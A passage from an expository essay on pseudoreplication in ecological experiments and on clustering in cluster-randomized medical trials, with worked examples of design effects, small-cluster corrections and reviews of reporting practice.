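Ecologists can calculate e with ordinary statistics, but they have to estimate l from their knowledge of the system. Where experienced ecologists agree that l is practically zero, p₀ is just e. If e is 0.05 and l is 0.3, p₀ is about 0.34, and more sampling in the same two systems cannot bring it below 0.3. Extra leaf bags at one spot had the same limitation. The two men disagree about whether an ecologist's judgment is good enough to estimate l.

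Hurlbert replied by considering a treatment that does nothing. With enough measurements, a significance test will almost certainly find a difference between two lakes, as in the beetle field. If the researcher chose the treated lake at random, that difference has a 50% chance of lying in the predicted direction. A false theory would therefore pass half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time in a properly replicated test at the 5% level. Hurlbert called this the "weakest, least rigorous sort of confirmation imaginable".

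Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details*, a rejoinder in the same issue of the journal, answered that the 50% applies only to someone who predicts just "more" or "less". He described a study of voles on islands in a large lake, which mammalian predators had difficulty reaching. The hypothesis predicted that vole numbers would be far higher than on the mainland, that winter grazing would destroy the woody plants, and that herbaceous plants would spread. He reports that all this happened. Nobody can randomly assign a piece of land to be an island, and islands also get more spray and piled-up ice, but it is hard to see how ice would produce that whole sequence. He also joked about Galileo, who is supposed to have refuted Aristotle by dropping a heavy and a light ball from the tower of Pisa. If Galileo had made a hundred drops, a referee who looked only at significance would have declared Aristotle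 right, because air resistance would have made the heavy ball land first by a statistically significant margin.

Hurlbert's calculation is correct for a prediction that gives only the direction of an effect, and Oksanen is right that a large and specific prediction is much less likely to come true by chance. But the all-statement argument works better for refuting a hypothesis than for supporting it. A single system that clearly breaks the rule refutes it, provided that nothing local masked the effect. As Oksanen stresses, a system that obeys the rule supports it only to the extent that the system's behaviour would otherwise have been surprising. The claim that an AI model cannot do any task of some kind has the same form, since a single success refutes it.

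### What the word covers

Oksanen described pseudoreplication as a stigmatizing label for experiments in which researchers apply inferential statistics to treatments that lack replicates or whose units share equipment. Hurlbert answered that it is an error of analysis and interpretation, which researchers can also commit when they have replicates, for example by pooling voles from several plots. He admitted that he had contributed to the confusion. The abstract of his 1984 paper applied the word to any statistical test for treatment effects in which the treatments lacked replicates. This was wrong, as he acknowledged twenty years later, because at least two kinds of experiment allow a valid test with only one unit per treatment.

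In one kind of experiment, the treatment is a quantity. A researcher might give six plots six different amounts of fertilizer, measure the crop on each and fit a straight line. The scatter of the plots around the line shows how much they differ for other reasons, and the researcher can judge the slope against that scatter. If the true relationship is curved, the poor fit adds to the scatter, so the test tends to miss a real effect.

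The other kind combines two treatments. Suppose twelve tanks cover every combination of three temperatures and four nutrient levels, one tank each. If nutrients have the same effect at every temperature, any departure from that pattern is chance variation among tanks, and the researcher can use it as the error term. If the effect of nutrients depends on temperature, the error term is too large, which again makes the test conservative.

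Both tests work because the researcher has treated six plots or twelve tanks separately, so they don't help someone who has only one treated pond and one control.

Hurlbert counted it as pseudoreplication when a researcher ignores a water system that all the aquaria of one treatment share. Oksanen also objected that this standard would condemn every experiment, because every treatment brings something unintended with it. Oksanen and a colleague once fenced voles out of some plots with steel netting. Hoarfrost formed in the netting and kept out the snow, and every bilberry twig inside died. Hurlbert replied that this is a separate problem, for which researchers use dummy treatments such as injections of salt water. Oksanen saw no logical difference, because in both cases the treated units share something besides the treatment. There is a practical difference, because the netting would do the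 same in every new plot, so replication does not help. A contaminated water system is an accident that would probably not recur, and separate supplies limit the damage.

In his rejoinder, Oksanen accepted that the label is fair when researchers present a contrast as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect but their design cannot support that claim. He proposed separate names for "perfectly designed experiments" and "experimental events". For an event, researchers would argue as ecologists did when prickly pear collapsed in Australia after a moth that attacks it was introduced. There was no control and no replicate, but the collapse was so large that other explanations were implausible. Researchers would have to say openly that the statistics do not establish the cause. This is close to Hurlbert's praise for the deforestation experiment at Hubbard Brook.

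Oksanen and Hurlbert still disagreed about error bars. Oksanen wanted them on every graph so that readers could judge whether a pattern in the samples reflected a real pattern in the lake. Hurlbert had urged editors to disallow them where they lend false support to a treatment effect. A caption stating that the bars describe sampling within one lake would largely address both concerns.

### Fish in one pond

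Schank and Koehnle criticized the concept of pseudoreplication on different grounds, because they thought Hurlbert had misunderstood statistical independence. Schank's conference abstract, *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, separates two concerns that ecologists had conflated. One is that samples close together in space or time are dependent, and the other is that the samples cover less than the hypothesis does. He wanted editors to stop using the concept to judge experiments, and he distrusted simple rules such as "always average" or "never pool". Schank and Koehnle developed the argument in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, published in 2009 with several commentaries, and pointed to more advanced statistical methods that other fields already used.

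Koehnle and Schank (2009) argued in *An Ancient Black Art*, their answer to the commentators, that closeness alone does not make data dependent. They used the example of fish that share a pond. In their view, measuring one fish gives no information about the size of the next, so the measurements are independent.

Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, a list of twelve corrections, replied that independence depends on the hypothesis as well as on the data. Random samples of insects from two plots are independent for testing whether the plots differ. If someone has sprayed one of the plots, the same samples are not independent for testing the effect of the spray. The fish show why. To someone who already knows the average length in that pond, one fish says nothing about the next. To someone who knows only the average across all ponds, a large fish suggests a pond where fish grow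 large, and so a large neighbour. Koehnle and Schank have the first person in mind, but a claim about a treatment applied to whole ponds puts the researcher in the position of the second. (Repeated attempts by a model are independent in the first sense, given the task's success probability.)

Hurlbert agreed that placing units close together is harmless by itself. In his first experiments, as a student, each unit was a single caged chickadee, and the cages stood 10 to 15 centimetres apart. He was concerned about whether units might affect one another and whether the researcher had interspersed the treatments among them.

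Schank and Koehnle also ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates an experiment many times with random variation. *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses* (Coss 2009), a sympathetic commentary, reports two results, that averaging the samples from each unit destroys the information within the unit and that it is mathematically equivalent to the treatment level of a nested analysis of variance. A nested analysis splits the variation into layers, here treatments, ponds within a treatment and fish within a pond. Schank and Koehnle concluded that averaging reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Hurlbert answered that the test for a treatment effect gives the same P value with averaging or a nested analysis, so its power must also be the same.

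An invented example supports him. Two untreated ponds have average fish lengths of 10 and 12 centimetres, and two treated ponds have averages of 13 and 15, with 20 fish measured in each pond. A t test on the four averages gives t = 2.12 with two degrees of freedom, and P = .17. In the nested analysis, the mean square is 180 for treatments and 40 for ponds within treatments. Their ratio is 4.5, which is 2.12 squared, so P is again .17. Neither test uses the variation among fish within a pond. Suppose that lengths within each pond have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. If the researcher ignores the ponds and compares the 40 treated fish with the 40 untreated fish, t rises to about 4.3 and P falls below .001.

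Averaging has less power than pooling. With four pond averages, a difference must reach 4.3 standard errors to be significant, compared with about 2 when the fish are pooled. Pooling would be legitimate if the ponds did not differ, but the researcher would have to know this, and, as with the vole plots, a preliminary test on so few units cannot establish it. Nested models remain useful when, for instance, a researcher wants to relate fish length to age or has many fish from some ponds and few from others. They cannot estimate how much ponds differ when each treatment has only one pond.

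Hurlbert also objected that the authors described the layouts in their simulations as block designs, in which each treatment appears within every group of similar units, when the layouts had no blocks. He made this complaint several times, starting with his review of the manuscript in 2001. His list of corrections never went through a journal because the publisher did not accept comments on comments, so he sent it to the other participants and to two professional statisticians. Koehnle and Schank answered that they saw no error on their part, and Coss declined to comment. The statisticians and the remaining three commentators found nothing wrong with the corrections. Hurlbert organized this review himself, so it carries limited weight, but anyone can check the point about averaging.

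### Rejected papers

By 2015, critics were objecting to how people applied the concept rather than to the concept itself. Davies and Gray (2015), in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, accept that the error is real and that researchers running designed experiments often have no excuse for it. But they object to reviewers who reject any study of a single wildfire, flood or fenced hillside. The confusion had spread even to their own abstract, which defines pseudoreplication in almost the words Hurlbert had withdrawn eleven years earlier.

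They circulated an online survey through their professional network, a mailing list for ecologists and Twitter, and received 103 responses. Of the respondents, 58% had faced a research question where they thought pseudoreplication was unavoidable. Half had struggled to publish, and 17% had never managed to publish the work. Among those with difficulties, 55% had had a paper rejected, and fewer than half of these could resubmit. Four people admitted that they had just hoped nobody would notice the problem. Respondents who had never met the problem in their own research were more likely to say that, as reviewers, they would reject such a paper or ask for resubmission (59%, against 36% of those who had).

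Davies and Gray acknowledge that the respondents were probably self-selected. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how common these experiences are among ecologists. The comparison of reviewers is also uncertain, because only a quarter of them had never encountered the problem, which would be about 26 people if every respondent had also reviewed. The gap of 23 percentage points would then have a standard error of about 11 points. The case studies are more useful for judging whether a reviewer was wrong, since a rejection alone does not show that.

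In one of these, a fence kept livestock off about half of a 640-hectare farm in southern Scotland, and Davies and a co-author compared the vegetation on the two sides. They tested only whether the sides differed. They then argued from ecological knowledge that grazing was the likely cause, because they had placed the plots close together, on the same soil and at the same elevation, and they offered this as a hypothesis for wider study. One journal rejected the paper for pseudoreplication, and the accusation delayed it at another. Davies and Gray distinguish between what a researcher can infer as a statistician and what the same researcher can interpret as an ecologist. The statistics support the claim that the two sides differ, while the claim about grazing depends on the absence of another good explanation. This is consistent with Hurlbert's definition, so the accusation seems to have been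 mistaken.

They even suggest that several small fenced plots on the same farm would have satisfied reviewers without being ecologically more meaningful. This is only partly convincing. Small enclosures do prevent animals from moving normally, and several plots on one farm would still represent only that farm. But a researcher who chose at random which plots to fence could have tested the effect of fencing on that farm, which is not possible with a single fence.

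Oksanen asked referees to drop the word and describe the statistical problem instead, and Davies and Gray agreed. Teachers still use it, however, and A. J. Smit's course chapter *Pseudoreplication* (2026) presents pseudoreplication to students as a common and critical error, with Hurlbert's 1984 paper as the main reading.

### One site and many

The two sides never disagreed much about the scope of a conclusion. In 2003, between Oksanen's critique and Hurlbert's reply, the ecologists Cottenie and De Meester tried to reconcile them. As Oksanen quotes them, one sample is enough to confirm something about an individual system, while "replication is necessary for population inference". Hurlbert cited their comment in his support, and Oksanen called it sound, although he thought that a well-made hypothesis could support the general claim by itself. Davies and Gray describe a researcher who studied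 an animal behaviour found on only one island and compared it with behaviour on other islands. A journal rejected the paper because there was only one unusual island, but one is enough if the conclusion is about that island.

How much neighbouring samples resemble one another is a separate and partly empirical question. Coss insisted that Hurlbert's assumptions about independence were hypotheses in need of testing, and Hurlbert's own comparison of four untreated sea enclosures was such a test. Davies and Gray cite a larger one by Ramage and colleagues, who compared the species living in contiguous forest plots to see how often a researcher would find a "treatment" effect that did not exist. The rate of false findings was 0% for the composition of tree species and 69% for stingless bees. The same layout could therefore be harmless in a study of trees and badly misleading in a study of bees.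 A researcher with one logged and one unlogged area can't tell from those two areas which case applies, and needs an estimate from elsewhere of how much unlogged areas differ from one another.

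## Why randomizing whole groups leaves fewer independent observations

Medical trialists who assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment also need to know how much those groups would differ without the treatment. They measure this with the intraclass correlation, which they use to calculate how many independent people would provide as much information as the clustered sample.

### Why trialists randomize villages

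In most drug trials, the researcher randomly assigns each patient to a treatment. In a cluster-randomized trial, the researcher randomly assigns whole groups, or clusters, and then measures the people in them. *Cluster Unit Randomized Trials*, a teaching chapter from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the example of a vitamin A trial in Indonesia. The researchers randomly assigned 450 villages to receive supplements or serve as controls, and compared the death rates of children a year later. Researchers have also randomized baseball teams, Boy Scout troops and student pubs.

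Researchers randomize whole groups mostly for practical reasons. The Indonesian researchers did not think it politically feasible to give vitamin A to some children in a village but not to others. Treating whole villages also meant that staff could not give a child the wrong capsule. The most common reason is to avoid contamination, in which people in the control group receive some of the treatment. In a trial in Belarus that promoted breastfeeding, a doctor who had learned to encourage it could hardly have withheld that encouragement from half of the mothers, so the researchers randomized maternity hospitals. Sometimes researchers randomize groups because they want to measure how an effect spreads. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) includes the example of vaccines, which can also protect people who did not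 receive them.

Cluster-randomized trials became common only recently. In a James Lind Library article on their history, Moberg and Kramer (2015) count about one a year in the medical literature of the 1960s and more than 120 in 2008.

### Lindquist's schools and Cornfield's warning

The first clear warning about these trials came from education, in E. F. Lindquist's *Statistical Analysis in Educational Research* (1940). Klar and Donner (2004), in a James Lind Library article about the book, know of no earlier clear account of how randomizing clusters affects the analysis. Lindquist, of the University of Iowa, wrote in the preface that he wanted to translate Fisher's ideas for students of education, so his warning and Hurlbert's both go back to Fisher.

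Many educational researchers at the time had test scores from many pupils and believed they could ignore small-sample statistics. Lindquist objected that the pupils came in intact groups, such as one school or one teacher's class, and that the sample size was the number of groups. He analysed the scores of 3,646 pupils from 24 schools, pupil by pupil and school by school. The analysis by pupils overstated the precision of the average score by a factor of four.

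He then criticized a design that educational researchers often used. Five schools, selected at random from ten, teach spelling by method A, and the other five use method B. The researcher pools the scores of all the pupils under each method, computes a standard error as if the pupils were a random sample, and calls the difference between the methods significant if it exceeds three standard errors. This threshold is stricter than the usual 1.96, but it offers little protection. If the true standard error is four times the computed one, the threshold is only 0.75 true standard errors, and the researcher would find a significant difference between two equally good methods about 45% of the time.

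Lindquist had little immediate influence on medicine, and educational researchers were still debating the point forty years later. Klar and Donner suggest this was because statisticians had not yet developed rigorous methods for correlated observations, and because Lindquist tended to put his new ideas in textbooks, where readers could miss them among the introductory material.

Medical researchers began to notice the problem after the statistician Jerome Cornfield published a short paper, *Randomization by group* (1978). Cornfield accepted randomizing clusters but objected to analysing the data as if trialists had randomized individuals. He called this "an exercise in self-deception" that "should be discouraged". Bland (2003), a British medical statistician, quoted the remark in a talk on the history of these trials. He admitted that he had ignored clustering in the past and suspected that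 many of his colleagues had too. Researchers still disregard such advice. Webster, Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis render interpretations*, criticize the analysis of a recent study that assigned groups of farm workers to training about heat.

When a trialist randomizes clusters, the average of each arm (the set of clusters under one treatment) varies more than it would with the same number of independent people. The trialist also has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for estimating that variation. Murray, Hannan and Baker call these two problems "Cornfield's penalties" in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative responses to intraclass correlation*.

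### The variance of a clustered average

Suppose a trialist measures m people in each of k clusters. Each person's outcome is the overall average, plus an amount that everyone in the cluster shares, plus an amount particular to that person. Let b be the variance of the shared amounts and w the variance of the personal ones. The total variance σ² is then b + w, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of it that lies between clusters:

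ρ = b/(b + w).

People in the same cluster resemble one another for several reasons. Some choose their cluster, as patients choose their doctors and people with respiratory problems may move to dry places. They also share outside conditions, such as a town's smoking bylaws, and influence one another. A trialist usually cannot separate these causes, but the calculation requires only their combined effect.

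Two people in the same cluster have the shared amount in common, so the covariance of their outcomes is b, which equals ρσ². Two people in different clusters have a covariance of zero. The variance of the sum of all km outcomes contains one variance term for each person, which makes kmσ². It also contains a covariance term for each person paired with each of the m − 1 others in the same cluster, which makes km(m − 1)ρσ². Adding these gives kmσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The average is the sum divided by km, so we divide its variance by (km)²:

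variance of the average = (σ²/km)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor, σ²/km, is the ordinary formula for km independent people. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. We can check the formula with Hurlbert's eight leaf bags at one spot. If the variance is v between spots and v between bags, as assumed earlier, ρ is 0.5 and the design effect is 4.5. The formula then gives (2v/8) × 4.5, or about 1.13v, as before.

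Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The effective sample size equals the number of people when ρ is 0 and falls to k, the number of clusters, when ρ is 1, because everyone in a cluster then has the same outcome. The formula assumes that the clusters are equally large. When they vary in size, the effective sample size is usually smaller than the formula gives.

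If a trial has 20 villages with 50 people in each, and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 people provide about as much information as 290 independent people. A trialist who ignores the villages computes a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.45, or 1.86. With ten villages in each arm, a useless treatment would then appear to have an effect about 29% of the time. In the NIH course *Pragmatic and Group-Randomized Trials in Public Health and Medicine*, Murray warns that the rate of such false positives may be 30% to 50% even when ρ is small.

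Even an ICC of 0.05 or less can matter when clusters are large, because the design effect depends on the ICC multiplied by m − 1. Murray gives typical ICCs of 0 to 0.05 for large groups such as schools and workplaces, 0.05 to 0.25 for smaller ones such as classrooms, and 0.25 to 0.75 for families and couples. In trials of whole communities, according to the NIH chapter, the ICC may be close to 0.001, and some investigators have concluded from such values that they can ignore clustering. But Bland shows that with an ICC of 0.001 and clusters of 500 people, the design effect is 1.5, so the trial needs 50% more people than if it randomized individuals.

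Clustering does little harm when the clusters are very small. Bland advised on a trial of care for terminally ill cancer patients, in which researchers randomized 554 patients by general practitioner. About 200 doctors might have had eligible patients, so most clusters contained only a few people. Bland therefore decided that the analyst could ignore the clustering. With three patients per doctor and an ICC of 0.04, which Bland considers typical, the design effect would be 1.08.

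The design effect also helps a trialist decide whether to randomize clusters at all. Suppose 20% of the control group would receive the treatment if the trialist randomized individuals. This contamination would shrink the difference between the arms to 80% of its true size, and the trialist would need 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many people to detect it. In the village example, clustering multiplies the number by 3.45, so randomizing villages would require fewer people only if contamination exceeded about 46%. Hemming and Taljaard point out that the allowance for contamination is often much smaller than the one for clustering, and they recommend randomizing individuals wherever possible. Although a larger sample restores the trial's power, contamination still makes the estimated effect too small. A trialist who can measure the contamination accurately, however, can estimate the effect on people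 who followed their assigned treatment.

### Adding people to the same villages

A trialist who finds 290 too few may want to recruit more people in the same 20 villages, since the staff are already there. To see how much this helps, divide the top and bottom of the formula for the effective sample size by m:

effective sample size = k/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size rises towards k/ρ but never exceeds it. For 20 villages and an ICC of 0.05, this limit is 20/0.05 = 400.

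| People per village | People in total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 200 | 1.45 | 138 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 25.95 | 385 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 250.95 | 398 |

The first thousand people are worth 290, and the next 99,000 add only 108. More people in a village make the estimate of that village's average more exact, but they give no further information about how villages vary. With the original 1,000 people spread over 40 villages, 25 in each, the effective sample size would be 455, which is more than any number of people in 20 villages could provide. (A tester who runs a model many times on a few tasks faces the same ceiling, with tasks in place of villages.)

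Adding more pupils from Lindquist's 24 schools, which had an average of 152 pupils each, may have provided little extra information. If his factor of four refers to the standard error, the design effect was 16, which implies an ICC of about 0.10. The 3,646 pupils then provided as much information as about 230 independent ones, and more pupils from the same schools could not have raised that number above about 240. If the factor refers to the variance, the ICC was about 0.02 and the pupils were equivalent to about 910 independent ones. The schools probably differed in size, so these figures are rough.

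Because of this ceiling, a trial with few clusters can lack adequate power no matter how many people each cluster contains. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, a trial needs about 63 independent people in each arm. Five clusters per arm provide as much information as at most 5/ρ independent people, which is less than 63 if ρ is above 0.079. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives the same limit for ρ, and a limit of 0.019 for an effect half as large. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, even a hundred clusters per arm do not come close to acceptable power for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations when ρ is above about 0.02.

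Trialists can also use the ceiling to find the smallest possible number of clusters. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units*, a trial protocol, does this. Randomizing individuals would have required 139 people per arm, and the researchers expected an ICC of 0.03. Since k/ρ must be at least 139, k must be at least 139 × 0.03 = 4.17, so each arm needs at least five intensive care units. With only five, each unit would have to supply a great many families, so the researchers planned for eight, with about 50 families in each.

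### Two clusters in each arm

The design effect accounts only for the extra variance, not for the shortage of degrees of freedom, which is worst when there are very few clusters.

Suppose a trialist treats two villages and leaves two untreated. As with the four fish ponds, a t test on the village averages is valid. With K villages per arm, the test has 2K − 2 degrees of freedom. Here that is two, so the critical t value at the 5% level is again 4.30 instead of 1.96.

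The threshold is so high because the trialist has only two villages in each arm from which to estimate how much villages vary, and by chance the estimate is often much too low. If village averages follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation will be less than half the true one in about 22% of such trials. A trialist who averages the villages correctly but keeps the threshold of 1.96 will find a statistically significant effect in 19% of trials of a useless treatment. Murray and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the analyst has to judge the difference between arms against the variation among the assigned groups and also take the degrees of freedom from the number of groups.

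The last column of the table below gives the required difference between the arms, in standard deviations of the village averages.

| Villages per arm | Degrees of freedom | Critical t value | Smallest significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 18 | 2.10 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 38 | 2.02 | 0.64 |

A trialist who does not want to assume a normal distribution can compare the observed result with the results under every possible assignment of the villages. Eight villages, like Hurlbert's row of eight units, can be split evenly between two arms in 70 ways, so the smallest possible P value is 2/70, or .029. With six villages, it is .10. Hemming and Taljaard therefore give four clusters per arm as the theoretical minimum for such a test, though they think a trial with more is much more likely to achieve its aims.

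Bland ran a simulation to show what happens when an analyst ignores the clusters. For each arm, he drew two cluster averages from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. He then created ten members of each cluster by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 to its average. There was no treatment effect, so a valid test would have given P below .05 in about 50 of the 1,000 runs and below .01 in about 10. A t test that treated the members as independent gave 600 and 502. When Bland tested the four cluster averages instead, he got 53 and 14.

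The ICC in this simulation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the design effect is 8.2. A design effect that large would by itself produce false positives in about half the runs. The rate was higher because two clusters per arm give a poor estimate of how much clusters vary, so the standard deviation that the analyst computes from the pooled members also tends to be too small.

Bland called his simulation very extreme. With the same four clusters of ten but an intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.04, the false-positive rate would be only about 9%. But larger clusters raise the rate, and real clusters often have hundreds of members. Bland also once refereed a grant proposal for a trial with just two clusters in each arm.

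### One cluster in each arm

With one village per arm, no degrees of freedom are left for estimating how much villages under the same treatment differ, so the trialist cannot separate the effect of the treatment from that of the village. Lindquist noticed this in the simplest design he considered, in which one class learns spelling by method A and another by method B, each with its own teacher. If the first class does better, the researcher cannot tell whether the method or the teacher was responsible. Assigning pupils to the classes at random does not solve the problem, because each class still has only one teacher. The design has the same fault as spraying one half of Hurlbert's beetle field.

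In a well-known 1931 tuberculosis trial, Amberson and his colleagues tested a treatment containing gold. They arranged 24 patients in two matched groups of 12 and tossed a coin once to decide which group would receive the treatment. Matching made the groups similar at the start, but something that later affected only one group could still distort the comparison. The single toss allowed only two possible assignments, compared with 4,096 if they had tossed a coin for each of the 12 pairs. The treatment therefore had an even chance of going to whichever group would have done better anyway.

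*Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for researchers in obesity and nutrition, warns that nobody can draw a valid inference from a design with one cluster per arm without untestable assumptions. For example, a trialist might assume that the ICC is the same as in earlier studies. If that ICC is 0.05 and the trialist measures 50 pupils in one school per arm, the effective sample size is about 14 per arm, which could still be enough to detect a very large effect. But if the true ICC is 0.15, the effective sample size is only about six per arm, and the trialist cannot tell from two schools which value is right.

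### Screening by parish

The Swedish two-county trial of breast cancer screening was large and influential, but its early reports did not account for the clusters. Bland and Kerry (1997) describe the layout in *Trials randomised in clusters*. The researchers divided the county of Kopparberg into seven areas, each with three units that were either parishes or municipalities. In each area, they randomly chose two units for screening and kept one as a control. They divided Östergötland into twelve areas with two units each, one for screening and one as a control, which brought the total to 45 clusters. According to the figures in *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, the trial included 133,065 women, an average of nearly 3,000 per cluster.

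The trialists had a good reason to randomize places. Screening needs publicity, and women in the control group might hear of it from their neighbours and demand to be screened. But in their 1985 results, Tabár and colleagues analysed the women as individuals. They stated that the extra variation from randomizing communities was negligible but, as Bland points out, gave no data to support this.

They could have been roughly right. Suppose that 3 women in 1,000 die of breast cancer during the trial, and that the true rates of different parishes have a standard deviation of a fifth of that rate. Nearly all of the variance then comes from which individual women die, and the ICC is only about 0.00012. But with 3,000 women in each cluster, the design effect is still about 1.36, which makes the true standard error 17% larger than the computed one. With an ICC of 0.001, the true standard error would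 be twice the computed one. Readers in 1985 could not tell which ICC was closer to the truth.

Duffy and colleagues reanalysed the trial in 2003 with a hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between places and between women separately. They still found a significant 30% reduction in breast cancer deaths in the group offered screening, and concluded that the criticisms of the trial were unfounded. Bland accepted the new result but thought that the critics had been right about the old analysis, and that its agreement with the correct one was "irrelevant". His position seems better because, although the reanalysis supports the conclusion about screening, the trialists in 1985 asked readers to trust an assumption about 45 places that they could have checked with their own data.

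## How medical trials changed their analysis and reporting

Duffy and colleagues reanalysed the Swedish screening trial with a hierarchical model, one of several methods that use every person's data without treating people in the same cluster as independent. By 2011, most trialists who randomized clusters were using such a method, but many had too few clusters for it to work properly. A reporting checklist for cluster trials, first issued in 2004, made some trial reports more informative but seems to have done little to improve the analyses.

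### Summaries, models and corrections

The simplest method is to calculate one number for each cluster, usually an average or a percentage, and compare these numbers with a t test, as with the four fish ponds. The analyst assumes that the clusters are independent and that their averages roughly follow a normal distribution. Bland values the method's simplicity but points out that it cannot adjust for differences among individuals, such as age. An ordinary t test also gives a cluster of ten people the same weight as a cluster of a hundred, which wastes information.

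A mixed-effects model, such as the hierarchical model, keeps the individual data. The analyst adds a treatment effect to the shared and personal amounts used to define the ICC, and usually assumes that the shared amounts come from a normal distribution. The software estimates the variance of the shared amounts, b, and of the personal amounts, w. The average of a cluster of m people has variance b + w/m, and the model gives more weight to clusters where this variance is smaller. With an ICC of 0.05, a cluster of 100 people gets about 2.4 times the weight of a cluster of ten. Pooling everyone, as in the vole study, would give the larger cluster ten times the weight.

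Generalized estimating equations (GEEs) require fewer assumptions about the distribution of the outcomes. The analyst specifies how the average outcome depends on the treatment and makes a working guess about the correlation within clusters, for example that every pair of members is equally correlated. The software calculates the standard error from how far each cluster as a whole departs from the fitted averages. This standard error is valid even if the guess is wrong, as long as there are many clusters.

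With few clusters, both mixed-effects models and GEEs give too many false positives. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials of a treatment with no effect. They used clusters of five people with an ICC of 0.15, to represent families, and clusters of 100 with an ICC of 0.01, to represent hospitals. Trials had 6 to 100 clusters, and they generated 50,000 data sets for each combination of cluster type and number. With six clusters, the false-positive rate was 18.5% for GEEs and about 8.5% for mixed-effects models, instead of the intended 5%. Even with 70 clusters, it was about 6% for GEEs and 5.5% for mixed-effects models.

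The false-positive rate of 18.5% comes from two errors. First, with three equal clusters in each arm, the fitted average follows those clusters closely, so their departures from it look too small. This makes the standard error √(2/3), or 0.82, times what it should be. Second, the analyst compares the test statistic with 1.96, although the right threshold for four degrees of freedom is 2.78. Ignoring the hospitals would give a rate of about 16% in the same trial, so with six clusters an uncorrected GEE was slightly worse than no adjustment. Mixed-effects models did better because they do not allow a negative estimate of b. If the six clusters happen to look unusually alike, the model still uses the variation among individuals, which keeps the standard error from becoming very small.

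Small-sample corrections deal with these errors by increasing the standard error or reducing the degrees of freedom, without changing the estimated treatment effect. With a suitable correction, both methods had false-positive rates below 5.2% in every scenario, as did the analysis of cluster averages. But Kahan and colleagues tested only clusters of equal size and continuous outcomes, and they warn that little research has examined these corrections with fewer than ten clusters.

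They also reanalysed TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion for patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. It had 936 patients but only six clusters, three of which used a restrictive transfusion policy and three a liberal one. Every method estimated that patients under the restrictive policy received 0.7 fewer units of red blood cells on average, but the uncertainty around that estimate varied greatly between methods.

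| Method of analysis | 95% confidence interval | P value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring the clusters | −1.1 to −0.4 | <.001 |
| GEE, uncorrected | −1.2 to −0.2 | .01 |
| Mixed-effects model, uncorrected | −1.2 to −0.2 | .01 |
| Mixed-effects model, corrected | −1.4 to 0.0 | .04 |
| Cluster averages | −1.6 to 0.3 | .12 |
| GEE, corrected | −1.8 to 0.4 | .15 |

The uncorrected analyses make a borderline result look convincing, but even the three acceptable methods disagree about whether it is significant at the 5% level. An analyst who tried all three could report whichever was most favourable, so with this few clusters it is important to choose the method before seeing the data.

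### Forty years of audits

Donner and colleagues reviewed 16 trials of non-therapeutic interventions from 1979 to 1989. Eight allowed for clustering in the analysis, three allowed for it when calculating the sample size, and only four gave a reason for randomizing clusters. Others did similar reviews, and *Cluster randomised trials in the medical literature* (Bland, 2004) collected several of their results. The table also includes two later reviews, *Impact of CONSORT extension for cluster randomised trials on quality of reporting* (Ivers, Taljaard and colleagues, 2011) and one by Kahan's group.

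| Trials reviewed | Years | Allowed for clustering in sample size | Allowed for clustering in analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 in sub-Saharan Africa | 1973–2001 | 20% | 37% |
| 16 of non-therapeutic interventions | 1979–1989 | 19% | 50% |
| 21 in two public health journals | 1990–1993 | 19% | 57% |
| 152 in primary care | 1997–2000 | 9% | 59% |
| 36 in three leading medical journals | 1997–2002 | 56% | 92% |
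| 60 in the same two public health journals | 1998–2002 | 20% | 54% |
| 300 sampled from Medline | 2000–2008 | 33% | 70% |
| 100 sampled from PubMed | 2011 | not assessed | 86% |

The two reviews of the same public health journals are the easiest to compare. Between the early 1990s and about 2000, the number of cluster trials rose from 5.3 to 12.3 a year, while the share with a proper analysis stayed at a little over half. In the later review, another 25% of trials allowed for clustering in some of their analyses. Quality may therefore have improved slightly, but readers probably saw more faulty analyses because there were so many more trials.

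Bland found a clearer improvement in one journal. He hand-searched five years of the *British Medical Journal*, spread over two decades. Three of the four cluster trials from 1993 ignored clustering, but all nine from 2003 allowed for it, after the journal had published a series of articles on the subject. "Perhaps statistician pressure works," he concluded. The numbers are tiny, and the journal has strict statistical refereeing, so his finding may not apply to other journals.

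A keyword search had found only five of his 18 trials, because trialists who don't know that clustering matters often don't mention it. An auditor who searches for "cluster randomised" will therefore tend to miss the worst analyses. Ivers and colleagues used a search that caught 90% of a known set of cluster trials, and they acknowledge that the 10% it missed may have been worse than the rest.

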